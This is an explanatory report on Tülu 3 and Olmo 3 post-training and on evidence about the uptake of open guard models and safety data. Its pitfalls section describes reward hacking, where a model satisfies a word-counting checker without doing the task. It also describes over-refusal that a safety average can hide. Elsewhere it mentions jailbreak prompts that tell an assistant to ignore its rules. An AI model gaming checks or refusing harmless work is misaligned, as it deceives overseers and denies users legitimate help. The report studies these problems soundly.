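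A long answer's log-probability is a sum over many tokens, so it tends to change more than a short answer's. Tülu 3 corrects for this by dividing each logarithm by the number of tokens in the answer, and sets β to 5. If the chosen answer in the example has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the terms become 5 × 2/20 = 0.5 and 5 × (−5)/50 = −0.5. The gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

In an early comparison, length-corrected DPO was the only method that improved on the SFT model, with an average score of 57.3 against 55.7. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2. But the team tried only one setting for ordinary DPO and six for the length-corrected version, whose scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the choice of settings mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

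The team also compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the assistant against a reward model. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 14 times as much machine time, although the team had not tuned the reward model.

### Rewards that a program can check

RLVR applies to prompts whose answers are either right or wrong. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is:

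`v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise`

Training then tries to maximise the average of:

`v(x, y) − β × KL`

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the DPO model. For a correct answer with a KL of 4 and a β of 0.05, the total is 10 − (0.05 × 4) = 9.8. The penalty discourages changes that would produce a few more correct answers but weaken the model's other abilities.

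Developers use a reward model to estimate judgements that no program can make, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. Each mathematics problem in the training set comes with its answer, so a program can check the assistant's final number against it. Using a reward model here would only add errors, which the assistant could learn to exploit. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward from such checks, the results were noisier and the GSM8K scores were lower.

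Ai2 ran RLVR with PPO, which uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward as the assistant generates a response. The recipe still needs a reward model because training worked best when the value model began as a copy of one.

Ai2 used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K's training set, 7,500 from the training set of MATH (a collection of competition problems), and 14,973 with checkable instructions. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7, and its IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score did not improve, probably because it was already 93.5. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used only the MATH problems, and the model's MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in 75 training steps.

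Progress on the tests used during development overstates the gain in general ability. Ai2 reserved a second group of tests and did not look at their scores while developing the recipe. Between SFT and the final version, the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose by 12.2 points, but its score on the reserved mathematics test rose by only 3.1, from 32.3 to 35.4. Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting is largely responsible. The model had learned to write answers in the mathematical notation required for MATH, which sometimes disrupted its working and caused grading errors on the reserved test.

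### What happened to safety

The SFT stage uses three safety datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each contribute 50,000 examples, and CoCoNot contributes 10,983. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model without them, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average of the other 11 tests also fell slightly, from 57.1 to 56.5, so there is no sign that the safety data made the model less capable.

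Even without this data, the model scored about as well on safety as Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant, which got 75.2. Much of the remaining data was written by assistants that already had safety training, and the model probably learned some of their caution.

The table gives the scores after each stage. The general score is the average of the non-safety tests, with 11 for the two smaller models and nine for the largest. Ai2 reports slightly different results for the smallest SFT model in different places, so its general score is 57.6 here.

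| Stage | 8B general | 8B safety | 70B general | 70B safety | 405B general | 405B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 57.6 | 93.1 | 70.6 | 94.4 | 76.3 | 87.7 |
| After DPO | 62.6 | 87.2 | 75.0 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| After RLVR | 63.2 | 85.5 | 75.1 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |

DPO accounts for most of the general gain and most of the loss of safety. One likely reason for the safety loss is that harmlessness was not among the four qualities GPT-4o scored. If a model fully answered a disguised harmful request, GPT-4o could have scored that answer above a refusal. RLVR gives no reward for safety.

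The loss is mostly on jailbreaks. On Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts that try to get an assistant to ignore its rules, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 after the final stage, still above the 45.0 that Meta's assistant scored. Over the same stages, its score on XSTest rose from 90.4 to 93.3, so the finished model was slightly better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound dangerous.

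The final safety score of 85.5 probably overstates the model's safety. Two of the six safety tests came from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which also supplied training data, though with different prompts. Ai2 reserved a mathematics test but no safety test, so there is no comparable evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. A team that mainly wants resistance to jailbreaks could start from the SFT model, which Ai2 also published, and add preference pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer.

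### Paying for labels and stronger models

The final training runs for the 8-billion-parameter model were cheap, at an estimated $1,700. They took about 864 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour): 192 for SFT, 80 for DPO, 72 for the reward model and 520 for RLVR. The estimate assumes $2 per GPU-hour, a price Ai2 has used for a later model.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's scoring of the preference data cost about $10,000, nearly six times as much as those training runs. This leaves out the computation needed to generate the answers that GPT-4o scored and all the experiments that led to the final settings.

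A team can avoid paying OpenAI for the labels by using an open-weight model as the judge. In a test on 10,000 prompts, Lambert and colleagues found that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked almost as well as GPT-4o, with an average score of 57.2 against 57.3. But the judge is still a very large model, and the recipe still relies on strong models to write the answers.

### Replacing the judge with two small models

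Geng and colleagues removed the strong models from the preference stage. They kept Ai2's SFT model and prompts, but had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model write every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version write every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they used no judge to compare the answers. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

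The table compares this with Ai2's own data and with two other pairs of small models. Each score is an average of 11 tests of general ability. Geng and colleagues ran the tests themselves, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Ai2's original pairs | Varies, many much stronger | 63.0 |
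| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |

Data from the best pair worked as well as Ai2's, although the model that wrote the chosen answers was no better overall than the model in training. Even answers from a much weaker model helped. When used to train OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, data from the same Qwen pair also matched Ai2's original preference data, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

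This can work because DPO trains on the difference between two answers. Geng and colleagues show this with a deliberately trivial goal, changing the number of bold headings in an answer. Their starting model wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1. The DPO model had learned that more headings are better, and it wrote far more of them than any of the training examples contained. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

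Real answers from a larger and a smaller model differ in a mixture of accuracy, clarity and completeness. Size is a rough guide to quality, but the labelling errors seem to do little harm. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model's answer.

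Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the idea for a much simpler model, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. If an arrow represents the boundary's direction, the classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between that arrow and the correct one. Training a student classifier to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves the student's arrow along the difference between the two teachers' arrows. Because the preferred teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards the correct arrow, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

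The difference also contains the teachers' errors. The student can improve if:

`(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a_s²) > a_s × e`

Here a_c, a_r and a_s are the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and those of the preferred teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The term e measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and the student is 80% accurate, the cosines are about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.81, and the left side is about 0.10. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point the same way, so e is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. Training has to stop before the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

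Language models are far more complicated than the setting of the proof, and the method has limits that the proof does not predict. Pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one left the student worse than before DPO, even though these were the strongest answers available. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

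The method also removes only part of the recipe's reliance on strong models, because the SFT model had already learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, many written by GPT-4o. The comparison above covers general ability, so a team that switches to small-model pairs should run its safety tests again.

### What Olmo 3 changed

Ai2 used this method in Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that it released in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think assistant, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct assistant, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, as Tülu 3 did, but Ai2 changed each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives several of the figures for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

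| | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1, with undisclosed training data | Ai2's own, with published training data |
| SFT | 939,344 examples | Examples with written reasoning for Think, then about 2.2 million more for Instruct |
| Preference data | 271,409 pairs scored by GPT-4o | Pairs based on Delta Learning, plus some judged by a GPT model for Instruct |
| Rewarded tasks | Mathematics and checkable instructions | Also programming and general chat |
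| Reinforcement learning prompts | 29,946 | About 105,000 |
| Penalty for moving away from the DPO model | Yes | No |

The open base model matters most to researchers, who can now search the pretraining data as well as the post-training data for the source of a behaviour. Ai2 included instructions and written reasoning late in the base model's training, so post-training no longer starts from a model trained mostly on ordinary text.

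Ai2 also replaced PPO with a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, which is a reason to keep all three stages.

In December 2025, Ai2 released an update, Olmo 3.1. It extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $226,000. According to VentureBeat, Ai2 also used the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model to train a 32-billion-parameter version.

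The table shows the Think model's progress on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025), unfamiliar checkable instructions (IFBench), general chat (AlpacaEval) and safety.

| Olmo Think 32B | AIME 2025 | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| After DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| After reinforcement learning (3.0) | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
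| After longer reinforcement learning (3.1) | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

The Olmo model's safety score rose at every stage, which shows that later training doesn't have to undo a model's safety training. Safety fell in the smaller Tülu 3 models, but the Olmo model started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve and less safety to lose. The longer run also brought the chat score back down to its post-SFT level, so a team that wants a pleasant general assistant might prefer to stop earlier.

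Ettinger and colleagues report more than the cost of a single training run. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a cost of about $2.75 million. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days, and much of that time went to repeated runs. For SFT alone, Ai2 trained the model at four learning rates, using 256 GPUs for 36 hours each time. Evaluation used another 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the team developed the recipe on its smaller model.

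### Where repeat runs go wrong

**Test leakage.** Cleaning the post-training data can't remove test questions that the base model saw in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which such leakage made meaningless rewards work as well as real ones. A team could then wrongly credit its recipe for higher scores. So for experiments that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, Ai2 also checked the prompts against its pretraining data. A team using Llama can't do this, but it can test the finished model on questions written after the base model's release.

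A model that refused every request would get full marks on three of Tülu 3's six safety tests, because they contain only harmful prompts. On XSTest it would score 44%, because 250 of the 450 prompts are safe. A single safety average can therefore hide an assistant that has become useless, so the refusal rate on harmless prompts should be reported separately. Lambert and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, helped with excessive refusal.

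In **reward hacking**, a model can learn to satisfy the checker without doing what the user wanted. If a prompt asks for a poem that uses the word "river" four times, a program that only counts words would accept "river river river river". Lambert and colleagues saw a milder form when they weakened the KL penalty. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4 on GSM8K, above the final model's 87.6, but tended to do worse on other tests. The team saved copies of the model throughout training and chose one that did well on several tests, a precaution that is easy to copy.

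Training on checkable instructions also encourages narrow learning. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval, which tests 25 kinds of instructions that also appear in the model's training data, but 24.3 on a new test with 52 other kinds. Some of the new instructions may be harder, and Meta's assistant shows a similar gap. Even so, a high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model will follow new kinds of instructions.

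The best learning rate for DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model depended on the data. With one mixture, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave an average score of 72.7, compared with 71.2 for 2 × 10⁻⁷. With another, the lower rate did better, averaging 74.4 compared with 71.1. During reinforcement learning on the same model, a learning rate that was too high made the model drift sharply from its starting point and lose ability.

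Scores also depend on the base model. After SFT on the full Tülu 3 mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. A team that changes the base model therefore can't use Ai2's scores to tell whether its run has worked and needs to train its own baseline.

Two training runs with the same data and learning rate can produce different models if the software averages errors differently. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900. If the software averages over all 1,000 tokens, the long answer has nine times the influence of the short one, but if it processes the answers separately to save memory and then averages the two results, they have equal influence. Lambert and colleagues found this problem in a widely used training library after their models scored lower than the same models trained with other software. They fixed it by adding up the errors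 instead of averaging them, and then had to find a new learning rate.

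## Finding out whether product builders use open guard models

Some small open guard models get more than a million downloads a month, but download counts don't show how many products run them. Makers can't see how people use downloaded weights. Teams that run a guard also have a reason not to disclose it, because an attacker who knows which guard a product uses can download the same model and test attacks on it. Most evidence that people other than the makers use these models is therefore indirect.

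### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | Strength as evidence of product use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting by a cloud company | Customers could run the guard without buying hardware | Whether any of them do | Very weak |
| Support in a software library | Developers could add the guard with little code | Whether any of them do | Very weak |
| Downloads | A person or program fetched the files | Who fetched them, and whether they ran the model | Weak |
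| Derivatives | Someone adapted the guard and published the result | Private adaptations, and use of the original | Weak |
| Surveys | What respondents report using | Everyone who did not respond | Depends on the sample |
| Text processed by a host | Someone ran the guard, and how much | Use on private machines and other hosts | Moderate |
| A company's account of its own product | A named product ran the guard | How common such products are | Strong for that product |

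Most claims about uptake rely on Hugging Face download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these counts and other data to track about 1,500 open language models. It explains that a download is any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files, whether a person or a program sends it.

Programs send many of the download requests for guard models. Software teams often have a server that rebuilds and tests their product after every change. If each test starts on an empty machine and downloads a guard model, 50 tests a day produce 1,500 downloads a month, even if the product has no users yet. Another company might check a million messages a day on 200 of its own servers but add only one download to the count, because it downloaded the guard once and copied it to each server. When a cloud company keeps its own copy of a model, its customers' use doesn't add to the count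 either.

Lambert and Brand found that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available to them. This supports the broad trends they report, such as the rise of Chinese models, but their figures also include large exceptions. In March 2026, Meta's Llama family still had the second-most total downloads, at 476 million. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to companies that run the models, Llama's share of the text processed by leading open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached a 27.2% share by the month after its release, but its downloads were not correspondingly high. A single guard model's download count could be just as misleading about how much it is used.

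Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that someone worked with the model. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, and Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has had more than five downloads and isn't simply a copy repackaged for home computers. Even with these filters, spam distorted the figures for June 2024. Derivative counts are also a poor guide to product use, because a bank that fine-tunes a guard model on its customers' messages is unlikely to publish the result.

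### Adjusting for size and age

Small models get far more downloads than large ones, partly because they are cheaper to run and partly because programmers use them in automated tests. Older models have also had more time to collect downloads. Lambert and Brand adjust for both with their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

`RAM = D / C10`

D is the model's total downloads a set number of days after release. C10 is the tenth-highest total among leading models of similar size at the same age. A RAM above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed one had at that age. Lambert and Brand don't use the average because one very popular model can raise it to about ten times the median. DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model, had 302,000 downloads a week after release. C10 for its size class was about 24,000, so its RAM was about 12.7.

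Calculating RAM requires a model's total downloads since release, but Hugging Face pages show only the past month's, so a guard's RAM can only be estimated roughly. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had 59,013 downloads in the month to 1 June 2026. At that rate, it would have had about 410,000 in the seven months since its release. Lambert and Brand's figures imply that C10 for its size class, 10 to 50 billion parameters, was about 173,000 at day 14 after release. For models of 1 to 5 billion parameters, C10 grew 18-fold between day 14 and day 60. Similar growth in the larger class would bring its C10 to about 3 million by day 60, so the guard's RAM after seven months is probably well below 0.2.

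This low figure compares a specialised tool with general assistants that people download for every kind of task, so it doesn't show that the guard has failed. OpenAI built the guard from gpt-oss-20b, a general assistant that had 68.3 million downloads in under ten months, or about 7 million a month. The guard's monthly count is less than 1% of that. Many people who download gpt-oss-20b are only experimenting, and others may use a different guard, but the gap is large enough to suggest that few of them add OpenAI's. Comparing the guard with other guards would be a fairer test of its popularity.

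### Download counts for individual guards

The table gives monthly counts from the Hugging Face pages for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Qwen's smallest guard, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and its larger version, and Google's *shieldgemma-9b*.

| Model | Parameters | Downloads in the past month | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 86 million | 4,494,080 | 9 September 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 1,334,225 | 11 June 2026 |
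| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 59,013 | 1 June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 5,595 | 24 August 2026 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 2,318 | 8 September 2026 |

Prompt Guard is built to detect attempts to manipulate an assistant, such as a message telling it to ignore its instructions. Unlike the others, it does not check for categories of harm, so its count is weak evidence about the use of Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful content.

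The two smallest models have by far the most downloads. Product builders may prefer them because they are cheap and fast to run, but developers also tend to use small models in automated tests, and the download counts don't distinguish between these uses. Library defaults could also contribute. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives developers one way to call many guards. According to its *Qwen3Guard* page, the library uses the 0.6-billion-parameter version by default, so developers who try it without changing this setting add to that version's count.

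Research also adds to download counts. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 guards and Wu and colleagues compared 18, and anyone who repeats such a test may download every model again. A few hundred research groups could account for most of ShieldGemma's 2,318 downloads, but not for Qwen3Guard's 1.3 million.

Download counts for a guard model can differ greatly between sites, so someone who checks only one could badly underestimate how often it is downloaded. Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, showed 864,400 downloads for ShieldGemma in May 2026. That total covers all three sizes since 2024 and works out at about 40,000 a month, far more than the 9-billion-parameter version gets on Hugging Face. By contrast, LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page, on a similar site, showed only 8,200 downloads in total by late August 2026, well below one month's count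 on Hugging Face.

### Where guards are available, and how much one of them runs

Several large companies offer open guards on their own servers. Microsoft lists Llama Guard 3 and offers OpenAI's smaller guard on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page. NVIDIA hosts Llama Guard 4 on trial terms and provides access to Google's guard with its *ShieldGemma Model Card*. Software libraries make guards easier to run on private machines. For instance, vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models, and its *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* page gives the commands for running that guard on a single graphics processor.

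All this makes a guard easier to adopt, but it is not evidence that anyone has. A host may add a model because a customer asked for it, the maker is a partner, or a long catalogue attracts business.

A library can also change how a guard behaves in a product. As described earlier, Mozilla.ai's library treats a garbled verdict from Llama Guard as safe, but it treats an unreadable verdict from Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard as a failed check. A developer who switches guards by changing one line of code might therefore start blocking messages that used to pass, or the reverse.

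OpenRouter's token counts give one measure of how much Llama Guard 3 is actually used. In early April 2026, they showed about 803,000 input tokens and 73,000 output tokens in a day for the 8-billion-parameter version. Each verdict takes at least one output token, so the model made at most 73,000 checks. A single chatbot with 10,000 daily users who each send ten messages would need 100,000 checks to screen every prompt. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million input tokens for the same model, so that day's input would cost about 39 cents there.

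So someone was running Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, but less than even one busy product would. This doesn't rule out heavy use elsewhere. A guard has to answer quickly and sees every message, so a company with many users has good reasons to run it on its own machines instead of sending messages through another service.

A company's own account would be much better evidence, especially if it gave the guard model's name and version, the share of traffic it checks, what happens to flagged messages, and when the company used it.

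### A survey of AI Alliance members

Researchers can survey companies about their use of open guard models. In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 survey responses on safety practices from members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that work on open AI. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Most relied on their own teams for safety knowledge, along with guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The tools they mentioned included IBM's open guard model Granite Guardian and software they had built themselves.

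They also did not trust the available safety tests. They most wanted better tests, then automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses), then better guardrails, which include guard models and other controls around an assistant. So there was demand for guards in 2024, but at least some of these organisations found the existing ones inadequate. OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral had not yet released theirs.

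It is hard to generalise from these answers because organisations that join a group promoting open AI are more likely than others to have tried open safety tools. Some respondents were also probably partners or employees of Meta and IBM, which make guard models and led the part of the Alliance that ran the survey.

Fewer organisations may also have taken part than the number of responses suggests. Enterprises made up 19% of the Alliance's roughly 140 members, or about 27 organisations, but about half of the 110 responses came from people at enterprises. Unless many respondents classified their employers differently from the Alliance, more than one person must have responded from some enterprises. The survey's percentages are therefore closer to shares of interested people than shares of companies, and neither measures how many products run a guard.

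### ROOST and OpenAI's child-safety classifier

A guard model only returns a label, so a product also needs a way to act on it, such as a queue where people review flagged content, a record of their decisions and an appeals process. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) provides this in Coop, a free program that organisations run on their own servers. ROOST also runs a community where safety workers try open models and send feedback to the makers. OpenAI takes part with gpt-oss-safeguard.

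OpenAI released its child-safety image classifier on 16 November 2026, and ROOST connected it to Coop the same day. Organisations have long looked for child sexual abuse material with hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. Hash matching can't find new images, including those made with AI, but a classifier can because it estimates how likely any image is to show abuse.

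Coop also makes it easier to qualify for access, which requires the ability to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house. According to ROOST, Coop is the only free tool that does both, so a small organisation can install it instead of building its own system.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520, of which about 100 would show abuse. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, and the number of images flagged wrongly would fall from 900 to about 420.

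Three outside companies tested the classifier before its release:

- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were new abuse material.
- The video company invideo AI banned the user in one in four flagged cases.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

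Specific results from named companies are better evidence of use than any of the download counts. But OpenAI chose which results to announce, and each company measured something different. The figures for fal and invideo AI measure how often flags led to a confirmation or a ban, while SafetyKit's measures how much material the classifier caught. A successful trial also doesn't show that the company adopted the classifier permanently.

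OpenAI (2026) released the classifier with a model card that covers its training data, performance, limitations and partner tests. ROOST describes the card as the first for a classifier of this kind. Makers have avoided publishing such details partly because the first to publish them exposes its own tool's failures while competitors' stay hidden.

The card does show a serious failure. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected. Other makers don't publish comparable figures, so an organisation can't tell whether switching to another classifier would help.

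Rodriguez and colleagues praise the disclosure and expect OpenAI to investigate the cause. Some of them work at ROOST, which helped with the launch, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI, because a user who knows about the gap can lower the threshold or send more images to human reviewers. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

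Uptake should be easier to measure for this classifier than for an open-weight guard, because OpenAI approves every user and processes every image. OpenAI could publish how many organisations it has approved and how many still use the classifier six months later. ROOST notes that a few companies make most of the reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing, and it blames a lack of tools. If that explanation is right, NCMEC's figures should show more organisations reporting as they adopt the classifier. The total number of reports is a less reliable sign, since a few large companies could raise it by themselves.

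### What discourages product builders

One obstacle is the delay while a guard model writes out its reasoning, which matters less for a forum that reviews posts after publication than for a chatbot or a voice assistant.

The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a single H100, a high-end data-centre processor. At $2 an hour, running one all month costs about $1,460, however few messages it checks. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page calls the smaller version the practical default. A hosted guard can be much cheaper: checking 10,000 messages a day with Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare would cost about $4.84 a day if each check used 1,000 tokens, including the list of harm categories.

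False alarms are likely to cost more than the computing. With a 5% false-positive rate, the guard would wrongly flag about 500 of those 10,000 messages. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take more than four hours a day, which a small company may not be able to afford.

A fixed taxonomy may also not fit the product, as in the earlier gaming forum example, while a policy-adaptive guard requires the company to write and test its own rules. Google warns that even ShieldGemma, which uses short written principles, is highly sensitive to how they are worded.

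Each guard also needs its own input format. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard won't work correctly outside the format it was trained on. A formatting mistake is easy to miss because the guard may still return plausible labels. A common library reduces this risk, which is a good reason for a small team to use one.

Licences are a smaller obstacle for most companies. Google asks users to accept its terms before downloading ShieldGemma and processes the request immediately. Users must also accept a licence to access Meta's guards, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page. The Llama 3.1 licence, which PaddleNLP reproduces, covers Llama Guard 3 and requires anyone who distributes the model to include an attribution notice. Compliance takes little work, but a company's lawyers may still prefer Apache 2.0, which they probably already know.

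Perhaps the most important reason is that a company can leave the guard out. OpenAI runs classifiers around its own products, so ChatGPT users get that protection by default. Someone who builds a product on a downloaded model has to add a guard, pay for it and deal with its mistakes. Neither Apache 2.0 nor the Llama 3.1 licence requires a guard, and users usually can't tell whether a product has one. The AI Alliance respondents gave legal concerns as their main reason for caring about safety, ahead of regulation and customer satisfaction. If other companies think the same way, a clear legal duty to screen messages would probably increase the use of guards more than a faster or slightly more accurate guard would.

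## Finding out whether model developers use open recipes and data

Model developers leave better evidence of what they reuse than product builders do. Many publish technical reports that list their training data, so a reader can search for Tülu 3, UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or WildGuardMix by name. But a developer might mention a recipe for any of four reasons:

1. To cite it as earlier work.
2. To use it as a baseline, by comparing a new model or method with it.
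3. To train on its data.
4. To repeat its whole pipeline for a model that others can download.

A new model can acquire some of Ai2's safety training if its developer trains it on the Tülu 3 data and keeps the safety examples, but not if the developer only cites Tülu 3 or compares the model with it.

### Two studies that trained on Tülu data

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that a Tsinghua University group pretrained from scratch for about $6,900. To test whether an improvement in pretraining would survive later training, the group fine-tuned two versions of the model on 264,612 conversations from Tülu 3's sources. They kept all three of Tülu 3's safety datasets (WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot), which supplied 10% of the tokens in the assistant's answers. Safety data makes up about 12% of Ai2's own Tülu 3 mixture, but that share counts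 examples rather than tokens. The two aren't directly comparable, because a refusal is usually shorter than a worked solution.

The version with the improved pretraining averaged 55.1% on 15 tests, against 54.0% for the other. Neither those tests nor IFEval, which the group ran separately, measures refusals or harmful answers, so the study doesn't show what effect the safety data had. Luo and colleagues kept the safety data when they wanted a broad mixture. To train particular skills, they also fine-tuned the model on two sets made up mostly of mathematics and code. Neither set included safety data, although one used mathematics problems from Tülu 3.

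*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared the Tülu 3 SFT data with SmolTalk, a mixture of about 1.1 million examples made for Hugging Face's small SmolLM2 models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled every conversation in both datasets by task, difficulty and quality. About 36% of the Tülu examples were mathematics, and 95% had only one question and answer. In SmolTalk, 70% of the conversations had more than one exchange.

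Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on average across 14 tests when fine-tuned on SmolTalk (51.4) than on Tülu (50.3), but it did better on programming with Tülu. The researchers then combined the best examples from both datasets into a new mixture, TuluTalk, which is 14% smaller than Tülu and 27% smaller than SmolTalk. It matched or beat both on the main tests.

It is less clear what happened to the safety examples. Llama Guard 2 labelled 97% of the Tülu data "safe". There are about four times as many safety examples as there are examples in the other 3%, so most of the safety examples must be labelled "safe" too. The first version of the filter kept only prompts rated "excellent" whose answers also scored well. A crudely worded harmful request followed by a brief refusal could easily fail both conditions, and the 14 tests would not reveal the loss. Djuhera and colleagues published their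 annotated data with the original identifiers, so anyone can count how many safety examples TuluTalk kept.

### Citations, baselines and research use

A citation is weak evidence that a team studied a recipe closely, let alone used it. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) calls Tülu 3 the reference open release for general SFT, but mistakenly says that having GPT-4o score answers on four qualities was one step in building the SFT data. Ai2 used those scores to build the preference pairs.

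Developers also cite work they have decided not to build on. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which aims to build a fully open search agent, credits Ai2 with releasing the weights, data and code for its agent DR Tulu. But DR Tulu started from a model whose pretraining data is not fully public, so it doesn't meet the project's definition of fully open.

Baselines are more useful to researchers, largely because Ai2 publishes a copy of each model after every training stage. Researchers can use these copies to see whether a behaviour appeared during SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of whether assistants reply in the user's own variety of a language, lists such copies for Tülu 3 and several OLMo models.

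Some researchers train on the data to test a method, with no plan to release an assistant. *CausalMix* (2026) used the whole Tülu 3 SFT mixture, including the safety portion, to test a way of choosing data proportions. This counts as use of Ai2's work, but it doesn't make any product safer.

*Typhoon-S* (2026) is closer to practical use. This recipe for Thai-language models combines 200,000 examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data with examples of tool use and Thai instructions. If the team sampled evenly, it would have included about 24,000 safety examples. The team says it used Tülu for general instruction following in English, so any safety training may have been unintended.

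### What the Apertus team took from Ai2

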